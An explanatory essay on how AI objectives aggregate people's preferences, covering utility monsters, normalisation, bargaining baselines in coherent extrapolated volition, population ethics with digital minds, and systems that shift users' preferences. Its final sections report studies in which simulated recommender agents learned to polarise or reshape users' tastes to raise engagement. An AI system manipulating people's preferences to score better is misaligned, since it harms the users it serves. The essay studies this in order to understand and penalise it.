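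The arithmetic supports part of this, because the monster's gain from taking everything has to be at least as large as the total everyone else would gain from sharing it. With eight billion similar people, that is eight billion times what one of them would gain from an equal share. But this sets a minimum only for how much the monster gains, not for how well off it ends up, since a being that starts in deep misery could gain that much and still be worse off than everyone else.

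*Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) replies to the utility monster objection by imagining a being that cannot be killed, lives for as long as the reader likes and suffers immensely at every moment. As Parfit accepted, suffering that accumulates over time has no obvious upper limit, so the example does not require unimaginable bliss. It is also much less clear that utilitarians should be embarrassed to say that everyone else's resources ought to go towards ending that suffering. This is a good reply for monsters that suffer, but it does little to address one that is already happy and enjoys grain more than other people do.

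Prioritarians answer the utility monster by giving more weight to gains for those who are worse off. They maximise what *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) calls a weighted sum of happiness. The alpha-fair curves are one way to set the weights. Suppose a monster gains 100 units of happiness from each sack of grain and each of 100 people gains 1. Maximising the unweighted sum gives the monster all the grain. At α = ½ it gets half, at α = 1 it gets the same share as each person, and at α = 2 it gets a tenth of a person's share.

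The same weights give a suffering monster a stronger claim. If a being stays the worst off whatever it receives, maximin gives it everything that improves its life at all, until the others are as badly off as it is.

### A monster made of units

Nozick's monster feels more than other people do. Under the stricter sense of utility, in which the numbers only describe someone's choices among gambles, a monster can arise from the choice of units alone. If the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 describe Bob's choices among gambles on three outcomes, then 0, 70 and 100 describe the same choices. If a designer records Bob's utilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and everyone else's on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome with the highest total will nearly always be the one Bob prefers.

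An unadjusted sum of such utilities therefore has no fixed meaning. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare six methods of choosing the scales, looking for one that gives each party "equal say". They focus on one person unsure which of several moral theories is right, but the same mathematics applies to several people. Range normalisation, one of the six, sets everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0. Variance normalisation, which they tentatively favour, divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance.

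Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of ten plans for a shared garden. Ann likes five plans equally and dislikes the other five equally. Bob loves one plan, hates another, and has mild opinions about the rest. The standard deviations of their scores are 0.5 for Ann and about 0.24 for Bob, so variance normalisation multiplies Ann's scores by 2 and Bob's by about 4.15.

| Plans | Ann | Bob | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
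| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Four plans | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.66 |
| Four plans | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.49 |
| One plan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.15 |

One of Ann's plans wins with equal ranges, but Bob's ideal plan wins with equal variances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation because it depends only on each person's two extremes. It favours people who sort everything into good and bad over people like Bob, most of whose opinions fall in between. Adding an eleventh plan that would be a catastrophe for Bob would further shrink the differences between his normalised scores for the other ten, although nobody would choose the new plan.

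Range normalisation also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Bob knows nothing about Ann's views, so that an extra point for any plan raises its chance of winning by the same amount. His best strategy is to give 1 to every plan he likes more than average and 0 to the others, which here turns a defeat into a ten-way tie. Under variance normalisation, his best strategy in that situation is to report honestly, because extreme marks increase the variance and the method then scales them down.

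This protection fails if Ann knows how Bob rates the plans. She can pretend to care about only one of the four plans that he rates at 0.4. Her standard deviation then falls to 0.3, and that plan scores about 4.99, which beats Bob's favourite. No method of this kind can remove the problem entirely. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any non-dictatorial rule that always gives a Pareto optimal outcome is open to lying.

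Some people would have Ann's advantage without lying. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), by the blogger Thomas Cederborg, considers an AI that maximises a variance-normalised sum for billions of people. One of them values only one option and is indifferent among the rest. With *n* equally weighted options, that person's normalised score for the favourite is about √*n* points higher than for any other option. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is only 2 points. With 10,000 options, the first person outvotes about 50 people of the second kind.

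Outvoting eight billion of them takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ options. That would be absurd for a garden, but Cederborg has in mind an AI choosing which successor to build. If the possible successors differ only in whether they give each of two people anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, there are already about 10⁴⁰ of them. (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by their prior probability instead of counting them equally, so the size of the advantage depends on how probable the favourite is.)

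Normalisation can also give a reasonable claim too little weight. If the wrong plan would put Ann in hospital but only annoy Bob, giving them equal ranges or equal variances makes his annoyance count as much as her injury. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly avoid this by normalising once over all decisions that might arise, so that Ann can have more at stake in one decision and less in another. This also prevents cycles in which the method selects A over B, B over C and C over A. But it requires far more information about each person, and someone who has more at stake than others in nearly every decision still gets only equal weight.

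### What people will give up for equality

Another way to make satisfaction comparable is to ask people to rate the same set of lives. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* with 300 people in the UK, chosen to match the population by age, sex and party. They read descriptions of five lives, from one with a wonderful job, close family and plenty of sport to one of illness, poverty and loneliness. Their median ratings of the five people's life satisfaction were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

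The participants then chose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. In the personal version, they faced a medical decision in which the gamble would leave them with a better or a worse life. In the social version, they were policymakers choosing between the same life for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know which group they would be in. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until they accepted the gamble.

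Excluding gambles that involved death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality. The typical participant weighted a loss about 2.2 times as heavily as an equal gain in personal choices and 4 times as heavily in social ones. Someone with a weight of 4 would accept an unequal policy only if it left fewer than one person in five worse off. Aversion to inequality was not significantly related to political views.

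This is relevant to Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up raw satisfaction only if a sure 5 is as good as a coin toss between 10 and 0. Most of these participants would not accept that the two are equally good. Cooper and colleagues used their answers to calculate the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. Averaging the participants' utilities gave 6.99 from the personal choices and 6.53 from the social ones. Using the median participant's utilities gave 6.80 and 5.69, respectively.

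Taken at face value, the results imply that the median participant would accept a loss of almost 1.8 points in average satisfaction in return for complete equality. But some of the gambles involved tiny probabilities, which people tend to treat as larger than they are. When the researchers corrected for a typical degree of this bias, the four losses shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

The study doesn't settle how to compare people, either. Before averaging the participants' utilities, Cooper and colleagues applied variance normalisation, which gives each person's utilities the same standard deviation over the current UK distribution. They point out that most of the median participant's "vote" then goes to avoiding the lowest levels of satisfaction, leaving little to distinguish among the higher ones. Using the median needs no common scale but ignores how strongly anyone feels.

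### Where gains are measured from

Bargaining theory avoids the problem of units by comparing each party's gains only with that party's own other possibilities. One solution maximises the Nash product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. John Nash showed in 1950 that only this solution meets four conditions: the result is Pareto optimal, treats the parties alike, doesn't depend on their units, and doesn't change when someone removes options the parties would not have chosen.

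The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops the last condition. It gives each party the same fraction of the most they could gain if the other gained nothing, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example of the assistant's hour, where the fallback is that nobody gets help, both solutions give each person half an hour.

The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differ if the second person can use only half an hour of help, so that this person's satisfaction stops at 0.5. The Nash product still selects the even split, which gives the second person everything they could want and the first person half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first person 40 minutes and the second 20, so that each gets two thirds of their maximum satisfaction.

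The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees that a party never loses when its own opportunities improve and the other's maximum stays the same. The Nash product has no such guarantee. Suppose two people start from (0, 0) and can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Both solutions give (0.75, 0.75). Adding the outcome (1, 0.7) lets the second person get at least as much as before, and usually more, whatever the first person gets. But the Nash product moves to (1, 0.7), which leaves the second person worse off, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.77, 0.77).

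Both solutions depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the first person could respond to a failed negotiation by deleting the second person's files, which would take 1 unit from the second person and nothing from the first. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −1), and the Nash product becomes 10*x*(2 − *x*), which is highest when the first person gets the whole hour. The second person then gets no time, the outcome the product was supposed to prevent, because keeping their files now counts as a gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first person 40 minutes, rising to about 57 if the threatened loss is 20 units.

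A designer can rule out threats by measuring each party's gains against a baseline of what the parties would do if they could not bargain. This stops someone who would harm others only to get a better deal, but not someone who really wants them harmed, because the baseline already includes that harm.

### A fallback that rewards wanting to hurt people

Cederborg found this problem in a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an objective for AI that Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Arbital's wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes CEV as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. The AI acts where their wishes would agree and leaves matters such as pizza toppings alone.

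People might still disagree after all that reflection. For those cases, Arbital refers to a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for weighing moral theories, rather than recommending a plain majority vote. Each person would have a delegate, and delegates could spend their limited influence on the questions they cared about most. A small number of people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then protect animals from a majority that cared only a little.

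The delegates bargain as if the vote would be settled by a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of deciding everything. This lottery is a random dictatorship, which also describes model training on pooled labels, but here it serves only as the disagreement point. It is meant to give majorities a reason to compromise. Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that it gives the most bargaining power to those who want to do the most harm.

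The post's example involves religious fanatics and torture on an astronomical scale, but one reader suggested a smaller version with five people, a cake and a spanking. Suppose four of them each rate sharing the cake among the four at 1, going without at 0 and being spanked at −10. The fifth would enjoy seeing the other four spanked as much as having the whole cake. If the talks fail, each of the four has a four-in-five chance of cake and a one-in-five chance of a spanking, for an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. They would rather give the fifth the whole cake, which leaves each of them at 0.

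Handing over everything is the most they would concede, and what they actually concede depends on the bargaining rule. The Nash product, with one factor for each person, gives the fifth person 60 per cent of the cake. If that person only wanted cake, the lottery would be worth a fifth of it and so would the deal. In general, suppose a fraction *p* of people want to inflict harm that the others rate at −*H*, on a scale where 1 is the others' best outcome. If they value inflicting that harm as much as having all the resources, the Nash product gives them a share of

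*p* + *p*²*H*, up to a maximum of 1.

The share rises with *H*, as Cederborg argues. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the argument and calls it more than sufficient reason not to use the lottery as a baseline. In the note's example, 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the others, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it.

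The minority gets more than its proportional share under all three rules, but the size of the gain varies. By the formula above, the 1 per cent get 2 per cent of the resources, double their share. If the two groups bargain as single blocs, the Nash product gives the minority 51 per cent. If the minority can make a final offer, it gets nearly everything. The note's conclusion that "they can steal the entire future" describes this last case, in which the majority concedes the most it would accept.

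Cederborg's fanatics are worse, because no amount of resources would satisfy them. They want heretics punished, and the only concession they will accept is a lesser punishment. If 1 per cent of people want a punishment that the others rate at −10,000, the others' fallback, a lottery, is worth about −99 to them, and they would accept any certain punishment less bad than that. The lottery never takes place, so the others give way to avoid a risk that exists only in the rules of the negotiation.

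### Replies to the argument

One commenter objects that human preferences are bounded. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment may already be close to that limit. Nobody would then accept that punishment for certain to avoid a small chance of something only slightly worse. Cederborg agrees that the deal would fail in that case, but doubts that anything a person can comprehend is nearly as bad as the worst outcome a powerful AI could devise.

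A bound also has to be tight to help. With 1 per cent of people wanting harm, a bound at −100 still allows the trade in Yudkowsky's note. With a bound at −1, the majority's fallback is worth 0.98, so they would give up at most 2 per cent of the future. But such a bound implies that someone would accept a gamble with equal chances of the worst possible torture and the best possible life. Few people would, judging by how heavily Cooper's participants weighted much smaller losses. Normalisation doesn't help, because multiplying someone's utilities by a constant leaves the ratio of losses to gains unchanged.

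Another commenter expects true fanatics to be rare and suspects that nobody would still want eternal torture after proper reflection. Rarity helps under the Nash product because the bonus depends on the square of *p*. One person in a million who wants harm rated at −1,000,000 gets only two millionths of the resources. Rarity helps less if that person can make a final offer, because the others would still give up everything. The same commenter also suggests that engineered minds may be capable of as much happiness as suffering, which would bring *H* close to 1, but is not very confident in either point.

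The commenter also asks why a designer shouldn't just exclude fanatics. Cederborg replies that the bonus would then go to whoever of those remaining most wants to hurt others. The bonus comes from how the negotiation works, so it doesn't depend on religion or any particular group.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that two obvious repairs to the fallback also fail. Allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off would rule out every option, because among billions of people each one, including doing nothing, is worse for someone. Removing the lottery would let a 51 per cent majority do whatever it liked to the other 49 per cent, even if the majority barely cared about the result.

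Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about another person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI considering it. In the cake example, the AI would ignore the wish to see the others spanked, and the fifth person would again get a fifth of the cake. Cederborg describes this kind of control over preferences about oneself as necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient. One difficulty is that some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment saves a heretic's soul. They would describe their preference as concern for the heretic's well-being, and the AI would need its own account of well-being to reject that description.

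## Averages that rise when people are removed

In the cases so far, every claimant stayed in the count whatever the system did. If a system can affect who exists or who counts, total and average satisfaction can move in opposite directions. Suppose three people have satisfactions of 8, 8 and 2, giving a total of 18 and an average of 6. Removing the third person lowers the total to 16 but raises the average to 8.

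Removing anyone below the average raises it. If *n* people have average satisfaction *m* and the person removed has satisfaction *s*, the average rises by (*m* − *s*)/(*n* − 1). For three people with satisfactions of 8, 8 and 2, removing the least satisfied raises the average by (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and the minimum from 2 to 8. Whether the Nash product also rises depends on the units. It falls from 128 to 64 in this example, but if a designer records the same satisfactions as 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, it rises from 0.128 to 0.64. The Nash product's ranking of outcomes is independent of units only when the number of people is fixed.

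### Counting whole lives

Philosophers have long used this arithmetic against average utilitarianism. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) lists seven earlier writers who claimed that the theory requires killing people of below-average happiness, including the economist James Meade and the philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Singer. In Nozick's version, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019), the theory lets someone kill everyone else if this would make the killer ecstatic, and so happier than average. In Hurka's own example, nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best anyone manages today is 10, and one person enjoys only 900. Each year's average would be higher without that person, even if nobody else became happier.

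The main reply is to change what the average covers. Parfit (1986) points out in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that the absurd conclusion follows only if the average covers the people alive at a particular time. If it covers everyone who ever lives, with one score for each whole life, someone who dies early is still counted, but with a lower score.

Suppose the three people would each live for 80 years, with satisfaction of 8, 8 and 2 units a year. Their lifetime totals are 640, 640 and 160, which average 480. If the third person dies painlessly at 40, that person's total drops to 80 and the average falls to about 453. But if the score is the sum of each year's average among the living, the early death raises it from 480 to 560.

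Whether averaging favours an earlier death depends on how lives are scored and counted. Hurka notes that if each life's score is its yearly average, someone who has had 1,000 units every year and can expect 900 from now on should die at once. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds a similar problem when each life has a single lifetime score that counts in every year the person is alive. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a score of 90, and another can either live to 80 with a score of 50 or die at 70 with a score of 48. The yearly averages add up to 5,600 if both live to 80, and to 5,730 if the second dies at 70. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the year it starts.

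The whole-life average removes the incentive to kill people just because they are below average, but it protects them no better than the sum does, because the two rules agree whenever the number of lives is fixed. If the third person's death at 40 gave each of the other two 1.1 more units a year, they would gain 88 units between them over the next 40 years and the third would lose 80, so the death would raise both the sum and the average.

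Averaging over whole lives also has strange results for births. In another of Hurka's examples, lives have contained 100,000 units of happiness until now, but a change in the climate means that future lives will contain only 90,000. That is still 90 times as much as the best lives today, yet the average is highest if people stop having children and humanity dies out. The average can even favour adding a miserable person over adding satisfied people. If 100 people have a satisfaction of 10, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to about 9.85, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls this problem by its usual name, the Sadistic Conclusion.

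### What the total buys with a fixed budget

Maximising the sum instead of the average avoids these problems. Removing someone whose satisfaction is above zero lowers the sum unless someone else gains. But the sum can rise when people are replaced by a larger number of beings who are each less satisfied.

Parfit called the extreme case the Repugnant Conclusion. However good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population has a higher total wellbeing even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit imagines these lives as containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes". The population acts like Nozick's utility monster, except that its wellbeing is spread across many people. Parfit thinks it is a better objection than Nozick's monster because people can imagine it.

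The conclusion is hard to avoid just by rejecting the sum. Suppose ten people each have a satisfaction of 10. Adding ten more people at 4, without affecting the first ten, doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to 8 then raises the total from 140 to 160 and makes everyone equally satisfied. So twenty people at 8 seem no worse than ten at 10, and repeating these steps leads towards a very large population whose lives are barely worth living.

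Limited resources make the sum's preferred outcome less extreme, because, as Parfit notes, it takes resources to make a life worth living at all. Suppose there is a budget of 1,000 units a year. A person needs 10 units to reach a satisfaction of zero, and satisfaction above that is the square root of whatever else they get. If *n* people share the budget equally, the total is

*n* √(1000/*n* − 10),

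which is highest at *n* = 50. With 99 people the total is no higher than with one, because nearly everything goes on upkeep.

Now suppose someone can create beings who get as much satisfaction as people do from the same surplus but need only 0.1 units for upkeep.

| Population | Satisfaction of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 person | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 10 people | 9.5 | 95 |
| 50 people | 3.2 | 158 |
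| 5,000 cheap beings | 0.32 | 1,581 |

Replacing the fifty people with the low-upkeep beings makes total satisfaction ten times higher, although each being is only a tenth as satisfied as each person was. In general, with a budget *B* and upkeep of *c* per being, the highest total is *B*/(2√*c*), and each being then has a satisfaction of √*c*. Lower upkeep therefore raises the highest total but reduces each being's satisfaction.

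Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious computer programs could be beings of this kind. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, or feel pleasures that human brains cannot produce. Unlike the lives in Parfit's example, theirs could therefore be much better than human lives. In that case, the objection to maximising the sum is that the people who were there first lose everything, not that the new lives are poor.

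### Killing and replacing

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that without demand for it there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. If only total happiness matters, killing a pig does no harm overall as long as another pig with an equally pleasant life takes its place. Singer points out that the argument also supports replacing nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals, a conclusion meat-eaters would not like.

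Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, draws the same conclusion for everyone on Earth. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill all humans and replace them with beings whose total well-being was even slightly higher. One utilitarian reply is that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. That may be true now, but it depends on the available replacements, which cheap digital minds would change.

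A whole-life average can also favour replacing people. Suppose there is room for only three people, and killing the third at 40 would allow someone new to live for 80 years at 8 units a year. The four lifetime satisfactions would be 640, 640, 80 and 640, which average 500, compared with 480 if the third person lives on and nobody new is born.

Measuring satisfaction by preferences makes replacement even easier. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new preferences created to replace someone's desire to live cannot outweigh it, if other people's preferences can. New preferences can take very little to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's examples of a wish that there be at least fourteen stars and a wish that a certain red button be pressed at least once. If creating and satisfying an agent that wants paperclips takes 10 units of resources, and one that wants the button pressed takes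 0.1, the same resources yield a hundred times as many satisfied agents of the second kind.

Averaging satisfaction doesn't stop a system from raising its score by adding easily satisfied agents. Suppose fifty people have a satisfaction of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 950 fully satisfied agents raises the average to 0.98 without helping any of the fifty. Normalisation doesn't prevent this either, because every agent's scale already runs from 0 to 1. The score rises much as it would if the system changed people's goals, except that here it creates new agents with easier goals.

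Singer answers Hart by treating a new preference as a debt that satisfying it only cancels. People don't make themselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. On this view, a million agents that want a button pressed add nothing to the score once someone has pressed it. But a child who will satisfy all but a few of her desires still adds a small debt, so the view implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by also valuing things such as pleasure and love, independently of anyone's preferences.

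McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that this brings back the original problem. If the pleasure in a child's life can outweigh her unsatisfied desires, then enough pleasure in new lives can outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. If it can't outweigh them, having children is wrong. I think Singer would find this hard to avoid, as would a designer who tried to build the same two kinds of value into a score.

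### Three limits and their costs

Greaves describes a series of theorems, each proving that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on a list of plausible conditions. Each list includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so one consistent response is to accept that conclusion. Any limit on the sum that avoids it must violate another condition.

One limit, which Singer calls the prior existence view, is to count only people who already exist or will exist whatever the system does. In the budget example, it gives no weight to the satisfaction of the 5,000 possible beings, so the fifty people keep everything. But it leaves out most of the harm in Singer's climate example. Continuing to burn fossil fuels would change who meets whom, and so who is born. The people living in the damaged world centuries later would not have existed under the cleaner policy, so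 the view gives no weight to how much better the lives of the people born under that policy would have been. A stricter version, which counts only people alive now, treats a future of bliss and a future of torment as equally good if everyone in them is yet to be born.

The prior existence view also doesn't protect the fifty people if somebody else creates the 5,000. Shulman and Bostrom note that once the new beings exist, they count like anyone else, and a simple utilitarian would give them all the resources.

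A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount α for each life, so a population of *n* with average satisfaction *m* scores *n*(*m* − α). With α = 1, the 5,000 beings score about −3,419. But an optimiser would still replace the fifty people. It could create about 233 beings of the same kind, each with a better life than the 5,000 would have (a satisfaction of about 2), and score 244. No number of people can score more than about 116 on the same budget.

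Critical levels also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. With α = 1, adding 100 people at 0.5 lowers the score by 50, while adding ten people at −3 lowers it by only 40. Raising α makes this worse, and lowering it makes huge populations whose lives are barely worth living score well again.

A third limit is a right not to be killed. Nozick treated rights as side-constraints, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. The known drawback, described on Pomona College's page on Nozick, is that a sheriff may not kill one innocent person even to save several others.

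Such a right also doesn't guarantee anyone the means to live. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income paid equally to humans and to digital minds that multiply quickly. Suppose 5,000 beings that need 0.1 units each join the fifty people, who need 10 each. An equal split of the 1,000 units gives everyone about 0.2, so the people starve although nobody has violated their right not to be killed. Property rights might protect them, but digital minds with equal votes could form a majority and change the property laws.

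Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still do very well if digital minds made the world vastly richer. Without that growth the compromise fails, because humans would get 0.1 units from a budget of 1,000, which cannot support even one person. The budget would have to grow to 10 million for humans to get the 1,000 units that the fifty people have now. The arrangement would also have to last after digital minds outnumbered humans. Designers might make the new minds want to preserve it, but Shulman and Bostrom question whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences to get their consent.

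## Systems that change what people want

People's wants change even when nobody tries to change them, and a system that serves someone for long enough will usually affect how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. An assistant that maximises Alice's satisfaction has to know whether to satisfy her earlier or her later preferences. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt, which may score best if the measure is her future satisfaction.

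The usual model of reinforcement learning cannot represent this problem because it has one reward function, which scores every action by the same standard throughout. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. An action can therefore have several scores, one for each state the person might be in, and the designer has to decide which counts.

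### The conspiracy example

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. Bob's ratings of each step under each set of views are as follows.

| Action | Original Bob's rating | Conspiracy theorist Bob's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
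| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designer scores each step by whatever Bob thinks at that step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because the original Bob is still the judge. Every later one earns 100. Over *H* steps, showing conspiracy theories scores

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200,

while doing nothing scores 10*H*. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The influence pays over any horizon longer than two steps. By the original Bob's values, those ten steps are worth −1,000, but the record contains one terrible rating followed by nine excellent ones.

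A larger initial loss would only delay this. Compared with doing nothing, the influence lowers the total by 110 once and then raises it by 90 at every step. If the initial loss were 110,000, the gains would still make up for it after a little over 1,200 further steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always bring the change about. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

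### Holding people to their first answer

An obvious fix is to judge every step by the values Bob had at the start. If he starts with his original views, the system does nothing, which seems right. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he then drifts back to his original views on his own, the system converts him again, because that step scores 100 by his starting values.

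This is lock-in, and asking Bob again every few months might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot with this objective could encourage the unhealthy thinking that a client endorsed in the first session, even if the client would later have questioned it. The same can happen to a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems which hold users to their historical preferences become more misaligned as the world around them changes.

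Judging outcomes by a person's initial values doesn't rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and rate every step of that life at −10. Judged by his initial values, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

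### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several such examples. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she is glad of the nudges and thinks the trainer should give them even when she is tired. In the table, Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts tired.

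| Objective | How it judges each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | By the person's values at that step | Influences | Does nothing | Influences |
| Final | By the person's values at the end | Influences | Influences, except at the last step | Influences |
| Initial | By the person's values at the start | Does nothing | Influences | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts | By the values the person would have had without the system | Does nothing | Influences | Does nothing |
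| Myopic | By current values, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Influences | Does nothing |
| Privileged | By one set of values that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time | By current values, which must develop as they would have without the system | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

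The first six objectives can all produce influence that somebody would object to. Under the final-values objective, which is the most permissive, the system converts Bob even over a single step, because the original Bob's opinion never counts. The system still pushes Derek under the natural-shifts objective, although that objective looks safer and Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the system had never existed. The last two objectives avoid unwanted influence in these examples, but only because the system never does anything.

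The columns for Bob and Diana match because their problems have the same numbers. Yet most people would probably want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can produce both results. A designer can get both by favouring the original Bob and the energised Diana, but has to make that judgement separately for every kind of influence the system might have.

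ParetoUD treats a person's possible selves somewhat like separate parties in a bargain, with doing nothing as the disagreement point. Over ten steps, converting Bob is 1,100 units worse than doing nothing by his original values and 2,000 units better by his new ones. Adding the two changes favours conversion, while maximin rejects it. So a rule that protects the worst-off can prevent unwanted influence if it compares the selves of one person. A drawback is that Diana's tired self can veto her exercise.

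When ParetoUD does act, the result can be troubling. In an example from the paper's appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Judged by any target he might have, this is at least as good as doing nothing, so ParetoUD allows it, even though Charlie's own rating of his day falls from −1 to −5.

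### What simulated recommenders learned

These examples show what an optimal system would do, but a system in training might never find the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with a recommender that offered each simulated user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed, based on research about social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's.

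The recommender learned a three-stage plan. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which the users had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, what the centrist already liked. It used the same plan on users who weren't part of its training.

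The manipulation gained the recommender very little. A crude and much less manipulative policy, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training runs still settled on manipulation. But they built the polarising effect into the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how far real readers would move.

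*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how much worse off such a strategy leaves users. The simulated users all started with similar tastes, but certain other tastes would make them more predictable and so easier to please. The table gives the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes. The third set is the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

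| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one. Its users were also more satisfied when judged by the tastes they had by then, but its service had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they note that not every real setting has this property.

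### Changes in real users

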